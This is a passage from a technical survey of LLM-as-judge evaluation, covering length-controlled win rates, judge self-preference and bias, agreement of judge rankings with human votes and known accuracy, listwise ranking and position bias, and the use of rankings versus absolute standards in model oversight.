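The θ terms are the strengths of the two models. The difference in length is d, s is its standard deviation, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra words matter less and less. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γₓ, which may affect the two models differently. The method has three steps:

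1. Estimate the difficulty of every instruction from all the models' verdicts together.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and estimate the other terms for each model from its own verdicts.
3. Set the length term to zero, predict the chance of winning on each instruction, and average these predictions.

Suppose a model wins 50% of the time with answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.8. Ignoring differences in difficulty, the extra length adds 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61 to its log-odds of winning. Without that extra length, the win rate would be 35%.

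The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across the three styles from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were short, up 20 places. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

Developers could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The fit then attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of a version of Llama-3-8B still varied between 23% and 29% when its target length changed. Some of that change may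 be real, since a different length can make an answer more or less useful.

Arena-Hard-Auto's correction also adjusts for headers, bold text and lists. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to write more detailed answers, its uncorrected score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but its corrected score fell slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. Telling it to use more formatting barely changed the uncorrected score but lowered the corrected one to 34.9, so the correction seems to have penalized the model for formatting that hadn't helped it.

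### When the judge and the baseline share a developer

GPT-4 Turbo may favour its own style when it compares its answers with another model's. Suppose this adds 0.3 log-odds to the answers of every OpenAI model, and all the models are equally good. With an OpenAI baseline, other OpenAI models win 50% of the time and outside models win 43%. With an outside baseline, OpenAI models win 57% and outside models 50%. OpenAI models lead by the same amount either way. If the bias is this simple, changing the baseline shifts all the win rates but leaves the bias in the ranking, so changing the judge is more likely to help.

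Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did and Claude models lower. Combining its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the bias and raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 93.2% to 96.5%. Gemini alone reached 95.2%, so using a better judge may account for much of the improvement.

Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three produced the same ranking. Claude and Mistral both rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. But the five models differed widely in strength, so a small bias could hardly have changed the ranking.

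### Replacing a baseline

A baseline has to change as models improve, because a mid-level model soon becomes a weak one. The January 2025 version of o3-mini, which Arena-Hard uses, was the most informative baseline in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test, but it is probably too weak to separate the leading models of late 2026.

Win rates against the old and new baselines aren't comparable. If the new baseline is 1 log-odds stronger, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a 70% win rate will fall to 46%. Dubois and colleagues point out that their fitted model can also predict a leaderboard for any other baseline. But these predictions assume that each pair's result follows from the two models' results against the old baseline. The shifts in Xu and colleagues' rankings show that this is only roughly true, so it is safer to run the old models against the new baseline.

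When a developer withdraws a baseline model, its stored answers to the existing prompts remain usable. A benchmark needs a new baseline only when it adds prompts. Losing the judge is worse, because no one can evaluate new models the same way as old ones. Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several benchmarks have used, and that providers can also change a closed model without notice. They recommend open-weight judges, which researchers can keep.

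Their software can also compare a new model with stored answers from many Chatbot Arena models instead of a fixed baseline. It combines the verdicts with existing human votes to estimate a rating for the new model. This takes 1,000 judged comparisons, not many more than AlpacaEval's 805, and the result doesn't depend on a single opponent.

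## How well rankings of whole systems match human votes and known accuracy

A leaderboard needs the right order of models, not the right verdict on every prompt, so a judge that makes many mistakes can still be useful. Suppose model A's answers are better than model B's on a share w of prompts, and the judge picks the better answer with probability q, whichever model wrote it. Then:

judge's win rate for A − 0.5 = (2q − 1)(w − 0.5)

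If system A is better than system B on 60% of prompts and the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, A's expected win rate is 54%. On average, the judge's mistakes shrink A's lead but don't reverse it. A would come out ahead about 79% of the time on a benchmark of 100 prompts and about 96% on one of 500.

A second judge makes mistakes only in B's favour, choosing B on a fifth of the prompts where A is better. It is right on 88% of prompts, far more than the first judge, but it gives A a win rate of only 48%. It therefore wrongly ranks B above A, and using more prompts makes that result more certain.

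*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that a judge treating every model alike can identify the right ranking when answers have two levels of quality, but not necessarily when they have three or more. For example, suppose half of model A's answers deserve a 1 and half a 3, while 90% of model B's deserve a 2 and the rest a 3. B is better on average, 2.1 against 2.0. If the judge gives a 1 to every answer that deserves a 2, B's average falls to 1.2 while A's stays at 2.0, so A ranks first.

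### Marking trivia answers

Another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, by Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), tested judges that gave only two grades, correct or incorrect. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and each judge graded every answer with access to reference answers. People graded the same answers and agreed with one another almost perfectly. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that people, two of the judges and a simple program marked correct. The program checked whether the answer contained a reference answer.

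| Model | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral 7B | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 83.8 | 82.5 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 72.8 | 71.5 | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 72.3 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.8 | 69.8 | 80.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 62.5 | 60.5 | 72.5 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 60.8 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 56.5 | 59.0 | 74.8 | 46.3 |
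| Llama-2 7B chat | 56.0 | 54.5 | 69.0 | 39.0 |

On single answers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people far more than Mistral 7B did, with a Scott's pi (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.87 compared with 0.66. But when the models were ranked, GPT-4 Turbo put two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, while Mistral got three wrong and the text match only one.

Thakur and colleagues describe a lenient judge with two numbers. It gives the right mark with probability P, and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability L. A model with true accuracy t then gets an expected score of:

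P·t + (1 − P)·L

Mistral's estimated P was 0.70 and its estimated L was 0.87. With these values, it would give models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% scores of 68% and 82%, which are too high but in the right order. The order can be wrong when the judge is more lenient towards some models than others. Mistral scored most models 5 to 13 points too high, but it scored Llama-2 13B chat 18 points too high and so ranked it above two more accurate models.

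They report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral and 0.93 for Llama-3 70B, and conclude that Mistral outperformed the better Llama judges at ranking. But each figure is an average over five random selections of six models. Llama-3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo rank the full set of nine in the same order, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.98 probably comes from the sampling. The models' accuracy also ranged from 56% to 92%, which made most pairs easy to order.

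### Ranking by accuracy without an answer key

Remeli and Hardt tested whether pairwise comparisons could recover the order of models by accuracy without an answer key. They used five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school maths) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers, and excluded questions that make no sense without options.

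The judge saw two answers and chose the one it thought more likely to be correct, with no ties allowed. For each benchmark, a Bradley–Terry model used 5,000 to 115,000 of these comparisons to rank 10 to 27 models. The alternative was direct grading, in which the same judge saw one answer at a time and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as the judge, comparison put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks, and the Spearman correlation between the resulting ranking and true accuracy was above 0.9 on each. The test excluded models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which made the task easier, but restoring some of these on GSM8K lowered Kendall's tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

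SimpleQA was much harder for the judge, which answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly itself. Comparison misordered 20% of the model pairs, while direct grading misordered 38.2%. So the judge could partly rank models on facts it mostly didn't know, possibly because choosing the more plausible of two answers takes less knowledge than deciding whether either is true.

In their abstract, Remeli and Hardt claim a Spearman correlation above 0.9 across the five benchmarks and a large advantage over direct grading when the judge is weak. On SimpleQA, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.86, because the ranking of 11 models puts at least 11 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order. SimpleQA is also their main evidence for the advantage with weak judges, so the high correlations and the large advantage come from different benchmarks.

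### When direct grading does better

The table gives Kendall's tau with the accuracy ranking for all five judges. The last two columns average the other four benchmarks.

| Judge | Own accuracy on SimpleQA | SimpleQA, comparison | SimpleQA, direct | Others, comparison | Others, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
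| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

For the three OpenAI judges, direct grading was slightly better on average than comparison on benchmarks other than SimpleQA. With o3 on SimpleQA, direct grading misordered one pair of models, while comparison misordered five. Comparison had a large advantage mainly with Phi-4, whose direct grades were poor on every benchmark.

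Phi-4's correlation on SimpleQA was negative because it marked 77% of refusals as incorrect, while the accuracy ranking ignored them. This pushed down the Claude models that refused most often. Remeli and Hardt had removed refusals from the comparisons, so the problem affected only direct grading. It may also explain part of gpt-oss-20b's poor result.

Among the four weak judges on SimpleQA, only Gemma-3-27B ranked the models much better with direct grades than with comparisons. It marked over 91% of attempted answers correct, although even the best models were right only about half the time. But it marked 8% to 22% of answers from the three least accurate models as incorrect, compared with 1% to 2% for the three most accurate. Remeli and Hardt treat it as luck that the judge's errors followed the true ranking. Gemma may instead have recognised some of the worst answers and marked the rest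 correct. In that case, its grades would be inaccurate but still rank the models reasonably well, as Mistral's did on the trivia questions.

### Style and repeated text

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. Surprisingly, then, correcting for style and self-preference barely changed these rankings. When Remeli and Hardt kept only the pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, tau fell from 0.80 to 0.68, still far better than chance. Even in these pairs, the model that was more accurate overall tended to win.

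One reason was what they call echo, where a model gives its final answer but keeps writing, repeating a sentence or inventing further questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, their detector found echo in 98% of answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, and in none from GPT-4o. A judge that penalises echo therefore tends to favour more accurate models.

To test whether echo changed the verdicts, they took 500 pairs without it and added three copies of the question and answer to the end of one answer. When both answers were right or both wrong, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time with no echo, 29% when A had the echo and 81% when B had it. The 52-point difference between echo on A and echo on B fell to 7 points on 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, which couldn't be distinguished from zero. With this smaller sample, the true effect could be as large as about 20 points, but correctness clearly mattered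 more than echo.

Echo helps a judge rank models correctly only if weaker models echo more. Among polished chat models that all stop on time, a judge choosing between two equally correct answers would have to rely on other features, which may be unrelated to accuracy.

### Rankings checked against human votes

Systems can't be ranked by accuracy on open-ended questions, so researchers usually compare a judge's ranking with human votes. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used 63 systems' answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. Ten LLMs judged every answer in four formats. Eight reward models, which are trained to output a single quality score, also scored the answers. Counting each LLM in each format separately, this made 48 judges and about 1.5 million scores. The study compared the judges' rankings with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, which included 59 of the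 systems.

The numeric judge gave each answer a score from 0 to 100, and the verbal judge chose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". In the probability format, the judge said whether the answer was good, and the score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In the baseline format, the judge compared the answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. For six of the judges, the table shows Kendall's tau between the human ranking and the judge's ranking by Bradley–Terry strength. The average in the last row covers all ten LLMs and the other ways of combining scores.

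| Judge | Numeric | Verbal | Probability | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The numeric and verbal formats, in which the judge states a rating for each answer, were significantly better than the probability and baseline formats. They beat the baseline format even though GPT-4o did better on individual items in MT-Bench and RewardBench when it chose between two answers than when it scored them separately. Tied scores probably explain much of this difference, because they hurt accuracy on single pairs but matter less over many prompts.

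The result doesn't show that scoring generally ranks systems better than pairwise judging. Gera and colleagues used one old baseline and collected one judgment per answer, with the system's answer always first. They didn't compare every pair of systems, although doing so improved the match with human votes only slightly in Xu and colleagues' tournament. The probability format also differs from averaging the possible scores on a scale. Its yes-or-no probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, which made it hard to separate good answers from excellent ones.

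GPT-4o was the notable exception, as it ranked systems best when comparing them with a baseline. This result fits the theory that comparison helps stronger judges, but those of the large Llama and Mistral models don't, because they did worse with baseline comparisons.

Gera and colleagues also measured each judge's bias towards each system, defined as the average difference between the win rates that the judge and people gave it. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They underrated the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. The judges may have underrated it because its answers were short, since the same model rose 20 places when AlpacaEval corrected for length. Judges whose bias varied more between systems produced worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56).

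Exaggerating the gap between two systems was less harmful, because it doesn't change their order if the judge favors the right one. When people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. Judges that exaggerated more also tended to rank systems more accurately (correlation 0.55).

Human votes are an imperfect standard here because the voters used different prompts from the judges. The correlation can also be much lower on other tasks. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports that Spearman correlations between LLM judges and human panels on marketing ideas were typically no higher than 0.35.

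### Newer judges on the same votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided the mismatch in prompts by having five recent models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that already had a human vote. The answers came from nine systems, and each judge compared every pair in both orders. Kappa measures agreement with single votes, corrected for chance. People had a clear preference between the two systems in 23 pairs of systems, and the last column counts how many of those preferences the judge failed to reproduce reliably with up to 100 verdicts.

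| Judge | Kappa | Tau | System pairs in the wrong order (of 36) | Preferences not recovered (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with individual human votes but ranked the systems almost as people did. Each vote came from one user, so some of the disagreement was probably noise in the votes, which averaging removes. On 22 of the 23 pairs, these two judges needed 25 verdicts to reproduce the human preference, while reproducing it with human votes took at least 50 on eight pairs.

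Bias for or against Anthropic's systems explains much of the difference between judges. Voters ranked the three Anthropic systems last, but Luna scored them 25 percentage points higher than voters did, which put its ranking badly out of order. Haiku and Flash-Lite scored them 10 and 11 points lower than voters did, which did little harm to their rankings because those systems were already at the bottom. This bias may even have made the two judges look more reliable by widening gaps that voters also saw.

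A high correlation on one set of systems therefore doesn't guarantee a high correlation on another. If the Anthropic systems had been among the voters' favourites, the same bias could have lowered Haiku's correlation sharply. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have caused some of its errors. The votes measure preference, so Opus and Sonnet's lower agreement with them doesn't show that their verdicts were less correct.

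### Why restyling can flip verdicts but leave rankings intact

These results need not conflict with the restyling experiments, in which about a third of losing answers won a second comparison after a change of tone. Tripathi and colleagues restyled the losing answers on purpose, while Remeli and Hardt used answers as the models had written them. Natural differences in style can cancel out across opponents, and features such as echo can even indicate the better model.

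Style also has less influence when the judge always picks the correct answer if there is only one, but it can still change the ranking. Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 58% of prompts, A alone is right on 26%, and B alone is right on 16%. If style splits the 58% evenly, A wins 26 + 29 = 55% of comparisons and ranks first. If B's developer gives it a tone that wins 70% of those prompts without changing its accuracy, A's win rate falls to 43% and B ranks first.

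However, judges don't always put correctness first. In the severity experiment, an assertive tone often outweighed a broken formatting rule, though that is a subtler fault than a wrong answer. The newer judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests nearly always chose a correct answer over a wrong one.

Remeli and Hardt found that style had only a small effect on their rankings, but they didn't test models trained to win comparisons. The effect may grow once developers optimise for the judge.

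## Ranking many answers in a single call

A listwise judge that ranks seven answers yields 21 pairwise preferences from one call, which makes the format attractive for building training data. But the judge has to process several long answers at once, and how it ranks any two can depend on the others in the list.

### Three ways to ask for an order

The table shows three kinds of listwise request, with invented replies for the leap-year answers.

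| Request | Reply |
|---|---|
| Order the answers from best to worst | X, Y, Z |
| Compare every pair, then order the answers | X; X; Y, then X, Y, Z |
| Score every answer | X 8, Y 7, Z 2 |

Y gets a 7 here instead of the 8 it got when scored alone, because the judge can compare it with X. The scores also show how far apart the answers are, which a ranking does not.

The prompt that asks for comparisons first comes from Nectar, a dataset of 183,000 prompts with seven answers each. The judge's prompt lists all 21 pairs of answers in random order, and the judge writes a letter or an equals sign for each pair before giving its final ranking.

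In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models rank the four options of 1,140 multiple-choice questions, either by listing them in order or by scoring them all in one prompt. The two methods put the correct option first about equally often, within two percentage points for every model. But four of the models found the correct option 3 to 8 points less often when ranking than when choosing a single option, while the fifth, GPT-4o, did about 5 points better when ranking. The options were much shorter than typical model answers, so the task was easier in that respect.

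### GPT-4o on lists of six and seven answers

Wang and colleagues compared direct ordering with the Nectar prompt, using only GPT-4o because they considered the task too hard for their smaller judges. They tested both on lists of six answers from MT-Bench and RM-Bench, and on 1,000 prompts from Nectar. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad answers in styles that range from concise to heavily formatted.

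The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order. The number in brackets is position bias, the correlation between where two answers appeared and which one the judge preferred, so 0 means no bias.

| Source of the verdict | MT-Bench | RM-Bench | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences written before the order | 80.8 (0.033) | 62.1 (0.079) | 80.4 (0.086) |
| Order written after those preferences | 83.7 (0.041) | 62.4 (0.100) | 82.2 (0.092) |
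| Order written directly | 86.8 (0.056) | 69.9 (0.105) | 86.1 (0.118) |

Direct ordering was the most accurate on all three datasets, although it also had the most position bias. The bias was small, and because the answers appeared in random order, it mostly added noise.

The Nectar column measures agreement with GPT-4o's pairwise comparisons, not with people. Wang and colleagues replaced the dataset's original GPT-4 rankings with labels from those comparisons. The 86.1% therefore means that GPT-4o's lists contradicted its own comparisons on about one pair in seven.

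On MT-Bench, one direct list per question was almost as accurate as GPT-4o's best pairwise result (87.3%), which took 30 calls for six answers. The list was only slightly more accurate than pointwise scoring, with which GPT-4o reached 85.1% by rating each answer alone on a 99-point scale. The low figures on RM-Bench may have little to do with the list format. That benchmark requires a judge to rank a plain correct answer above a polished wrong one, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the other formats on it.

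They suggest that writing the preferences first hurts because it commits the judge too early, as written reasoning often did in pointwise scoring. GPT-4o's preferences were also less accurate when it wrote them all in one reply (80.8%) than when it made three-option choices in separate calls without reasoning (84.9%). Part of that gap comes from the separate calls covering both answer orders. Ties don't explain it, because using the token probabilities to break them left accuracy at 80.7%. A ranking based on these preferences will probably repeat some of their mistakes.

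A printed order also doesn't show which decisions were close, but the token probabilities can. Suppose the judge gives X a 50% probability of first place, Y 40% and Z 10%. Wang and colleagues calculate the preference for X over Y as 50/(50 + 40), or 56%. For Y over Z, they average the preferences from the first two places. The first-place preference is 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. If the judge gives Y 70% and Z 30% for second place, the average is 75%. On MT-Bench, this method reduced squared error from 0.168 with direct ordering to 0.133, while accuracy fell slightly, to 85.9%.

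### Which positions a judge favours

GPT-4o tended to favour answers that came early in the list. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) reports the opposite in preliminary tests of two open models, which ranked texts by how funny or persuasive they were. In one setting, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen ranked the first text lowest in 72.5% of 375 lists, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama did so in 38.9%. In another setting, Qwen ranked the first text lowest only 4% of the time.

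These results and GPT-4o's bias may both arise because the judge partly copies the order in which the prompt presents the answers. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to list the best answer first, so copying would favour early answers. The two open models listed the lowest-ranked text first, so copying would penalise early answers.

Asking for the list in both directions would test this. Zhao, Wang and Peng did so with their multiple-choice options. GPT-4o named the same best option in both directions 85.4% of the time, but gave the same complete order only 44.6%. The other models gave the same complete order 28% to 34% of the time. Much of this disagreement may be harmless, since three wrong options often have no meaningful order. Zhao, Wang and Peng didn't report whether the changes followed the order of the prompt.

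Some judges show little position bias. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), LLM judges produced 15,000 rankings of five answers. The answer in each position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias. The researchers still shuffled the answers for every call, which requires no extra calls.

### Lists too long for one call

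Search engineers dealt with long lists before most builders of LLM judges did, because they often have to order a hundred documents for one query. RankGPT, a method from 2023, uses a sliding window. With 100 documents, a window of 20 and steps of 10, it works like this:

1. The model orders the documents in places 81 to 100.
2. The window moves up to places 71 to 90, which now include the best ten from the first window.
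3. The process repeats until the window reaches places 1 to 20.

This takes nine calls. If the model ranks consistently, the ten best documents end up at the top in the right order, because each of them finishes in the top half of every window it enters. The rest of the list is only partly sorted. If the model mistakenly ranks a good document eleventh in the first window, that document stays at place 91 for the rest of the pass.

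In set-based sorting, the model picks only the best answer in a small set, and an ordinary sorting algorithm chooses the next set. Suppose a developer wants the ten best of 64 answers. Comparing them in groups of four leaves 16 winners, then four, then one, which takes 21 calls. To find the next best answer, the algorithm removes the winner and reruns only the three groups that answer had won. The top ten therefore take at most 48 calls, compared with 117 for the same tournament with pairs. A wrong choice can eliminate a good answer early, but that answer gets another chance once the algorithm removes the one that beat it.

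*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes an approach that takes even less computation, in which the model generates only one token. The software sorts the documents by the probability the model assigns to each one's label as that token. This is much faster than writing out the whole order. However, the probabilities reflect which document should come first, so they may be little help in comparing one weak document with another.

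### How a third answer can reverse the first two

If a judge prefers A to B, adding C to the list shouldn't change that. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Bradley–Terry model has it built in when researchers extend the model to larger sets. With γ as the exponential of an item's strength, as before, the chance of choosing A as the best of three is:

P(A) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B + γ_C)

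The ratio of A's chance to B's is γ_A/γ_B, whatever else is in the set. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows why this can be unrealistic. Suppose a model has to guess someone's favourite pet, and "dog" and "cat" each have a 50% chance of being the better guess. If we add "feline", the formula gives each word a one-third chance. It would be more sensible to keep "dog" at 50% and split the rest between "cat" and "feline", since they mean the same animal.

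Tripathi and colleagues tested whether LLM judges meet this condition on UltraFeedback, a dataset with several answers to each prompt. Llama-3 judges ranked answers A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B presented in the same positions both times. The table shows how often the judges reversed their ranking of A and B.

| Judge | Changed answer last | Changed answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
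| Llama-3-70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The position of the changed answer may matter because these models process text from left to right. An answer placed before A and B can affect how the model processes them, but one placed after them can affect the result only once the model starts to write its verdict.

The table may overstate the effect of the third answer. Tripathi and colleagues report no test in which the judges ranked the same three answers twice, so some reversals could be random. Many may also involve answers of nearly equal quality, where a small change is enough to reverse the order. But randomness alone wouldn't explain why reversals were more common when the changed answer came first.

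Zhao, Wang and Peng removed one option from each multiple-choice question and compared the order of the remaining three with their original order. GPT-4o's two orders were about 80% similar when the removed option was wrong, and 66% similar when it was correct. If their measure counts insertions and deletions, two random orders of three options would average 67%. So without the correct option, GPT-4o's new order matched the original about as well as a random order would, which is reasonable if it ranks wrong answers arbitrarily. The other four models scored even lower, between 50% and 63%, which arbitrary ranking can't explain.

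*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a test with better controls, using Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. The researchers put the options in every possible order and measured how much the results varied between identical runs. Each added option still shifted the odds between the correct answer and its rival by more than this variation, and the shift grew with the number of options. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the effect but lowered accuracy, a trade-off similar to the one in pointwise scoring.

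Near-copies are an important special case because developers often compare several versions of one model. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges choose among three answers, two of them from closely related models. When they pooled the choices over all prompts, the near-copy took votes mostly from its twin, lowering the twin's log-odds against the unrelated model by 0.10. If the three models were otherwise equal, that shift would give the unrelated model about 36% of the votes and the twins 32% each. The formula predicts a third for each model, while twins that were perfect substitutes would get 25% each.

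Much of this small effect may come from the mix of prompts. Suppose model A always wins on coding, while B and its copy always win on writing and split those votes. With equal numbers of coding and writing prompts, A keeps half the votes after the copy is added but B's share falls, even though the judge's preference between A and B hasn't changed on any prompt. Bakshi and colleagues did find a smaller shift within prompts, but it was clear for only two of the four judges.

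### Omitted items and unstable middles

A judge can also leave an answer out or list it twice. Longer lists give it more chances to do so, but these errors were rare on short lists. Zhao, Wang and Peng found repeated items in fewer than 1% of their four-option rankings after wording the instructions carefully. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven answers five times per prompt and lost only 48 of 2,762 prompts to failed or unreadable replies. A script can detect such errors and rerun the prompt.

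An unreliable order is harder to detect. The middle of a list is probably the least stable part, because an answer there can swap with a neighbour on either side, while the top answer can only move down. None of these list-ranking experiments isolates the effect of list length. A researcher could do so by putting the same two answers in lists of three, six and twelve, and checking how often the judge orders them correctly.

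Even the top and bottom ranks in Devine's lists were unstable. GPT-4 ran five times at a temperature of 0, and only the order of the answers and of its explanations changed between runs. Only 8.4% of top answers came first every time, and 20.2% of bottom answers came last every time. Requiring all five runs to agree makes the rankings look less stable than they were. If GPT-4 had one favourite per prompt and put it first 61% of the time, the favourite would come first in all five lists on only 8.4% of prompts.

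### Shuffling and merging several rankings

The usual remedy is to rank the same answers several times in shuffled order and merge the results. Devine used the Borda count, which gives an answer points for its place in each list. With seven answers, first place earns 7 points and last place earns 1. Suppose two rankings of the leap-year answers are X, Y, Z and a third is Y, X, Z. With three answers, first place earns 3 points, so X gets 8 in total, Y gets 7 and Z gets 3.

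Kendall's W measures how well the rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For m rankings of n answers, with S as the sum of squared differences between each answer's points and the average:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

In the example, the average is 6, so S = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 and W = 168/216 ≈ 0.78.

Devine used W to decide which prompts to train on. For each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, he used the answer with the highest Borda count as a good example and the one with the lowest as a bad example. He then trained an 8-billion-parameter model either on all the prompts or only on those with the most consistent rankings. The table shows average scores across six languages on MT-Bench and twelve on Belebele, a reading test with known answers.

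| Training prompts | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Belebele |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| All | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 | 66.9% |

Training on the most consistent half of the prompts gave the best MT-Bench score, and training on a random half did worse in every language. But the gain over using all the prompts was only 0.20 points, and most of it came from German and Russian. The Belebele scores fall and rise as the training set shrinks, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. GPT-4 Turbo also graded the MT-Bench answers, so the trained models may partly have learned the preferences of the GPT-4 family.

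Every version in the experiment used the merged rankings, so the experiment tests only the effect of filtering. Testing whether merging makes a ranking more accurate would require comparing both single and merged rankings with human labels. Merging should help when errors depend on the order of the answers, since shuffling changes those errors from run to run. Ranking seven answers five times takes five calls, far fewer than the 42 needed to compare every pair in both orders.

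Even a few extra calls may be too many for a search engine, which has to respond quickly. Training a ranking model on shuffled lists avoids the extra calls, but *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* reports that earlier attempts at this made the model less effective overall. The paper proposes estimating the position bias and correcting for it during training.

Shuffling can't remove the effect of irrelevant alternatives, because every shuffled list contains the same answers. To average out that effect, a developer would have to vary which answers appear together, for example by ranking random subsets and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the resulting pairs.

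## Relative preference and absolute standards in AI oversight

A ranking is enough to choose between two models, but not to decide whether either is good enough to release. The right format for a judge therefore depends partly on the decision its verdicts will be used to make.

| Decision | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Send a user the best of several drafts | Order |
| Rank models on a leaderboard | Order |
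| Choose the 50 riskiest outputs for a person to review | Order |
| Block an unacceptable output | Standard |
| Release a model | Standard |
| Find out whether quality has fallen since last year | Fixed reference point |

Even the first decision needs a standard if the system may decline to send any draft. For the last decision, a judge could compare this year's answers with stored answers from last year. A win rate against current rivals wouldn't work, because it falls whenever the rivals improve.

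Ranking models by preference can also favour a different model from judging them against an absolute standard. Suppose model Q answers slightly better than model P on 95% of prompts but gives dangerous advice on the other 5%, while P never does. Q wins 95% of comparisons, but a developer who can't tolerate dangerous advice should release P. An average score could hide the problem too, but counting the answers that score below a threshold would reveal it.

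### Two bad answers can look like two good ones

Imagine a judge that always prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one and otherwise tosses a coin. If two models have accuracies a and b, the first model's expected win rate is:

0.5 + (a − b)/2

A model with 90% accuracy has a 55% win rate against one with 80% accuracy, and so does a model with 20% accuracy against one with 10%. More comparisons would only make the estimate of that win rate more precise. Fitting strength scores to the comparisons doesn't help either, because the scores have no natural zero.

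Remeli and Hardt accordingly note that their fitted strengths don't recover the models' actual accuracies, only roughly their order.

### The case for comparisons in training

Comparisons are especially common in training. As *Peering Through Preferences* recounts, Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. In this method, a reward model learns from people's preferences and then takes the place of a hand-written reward function. For language models, it usually gives each answer a single number r, and training minimises:

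loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))]

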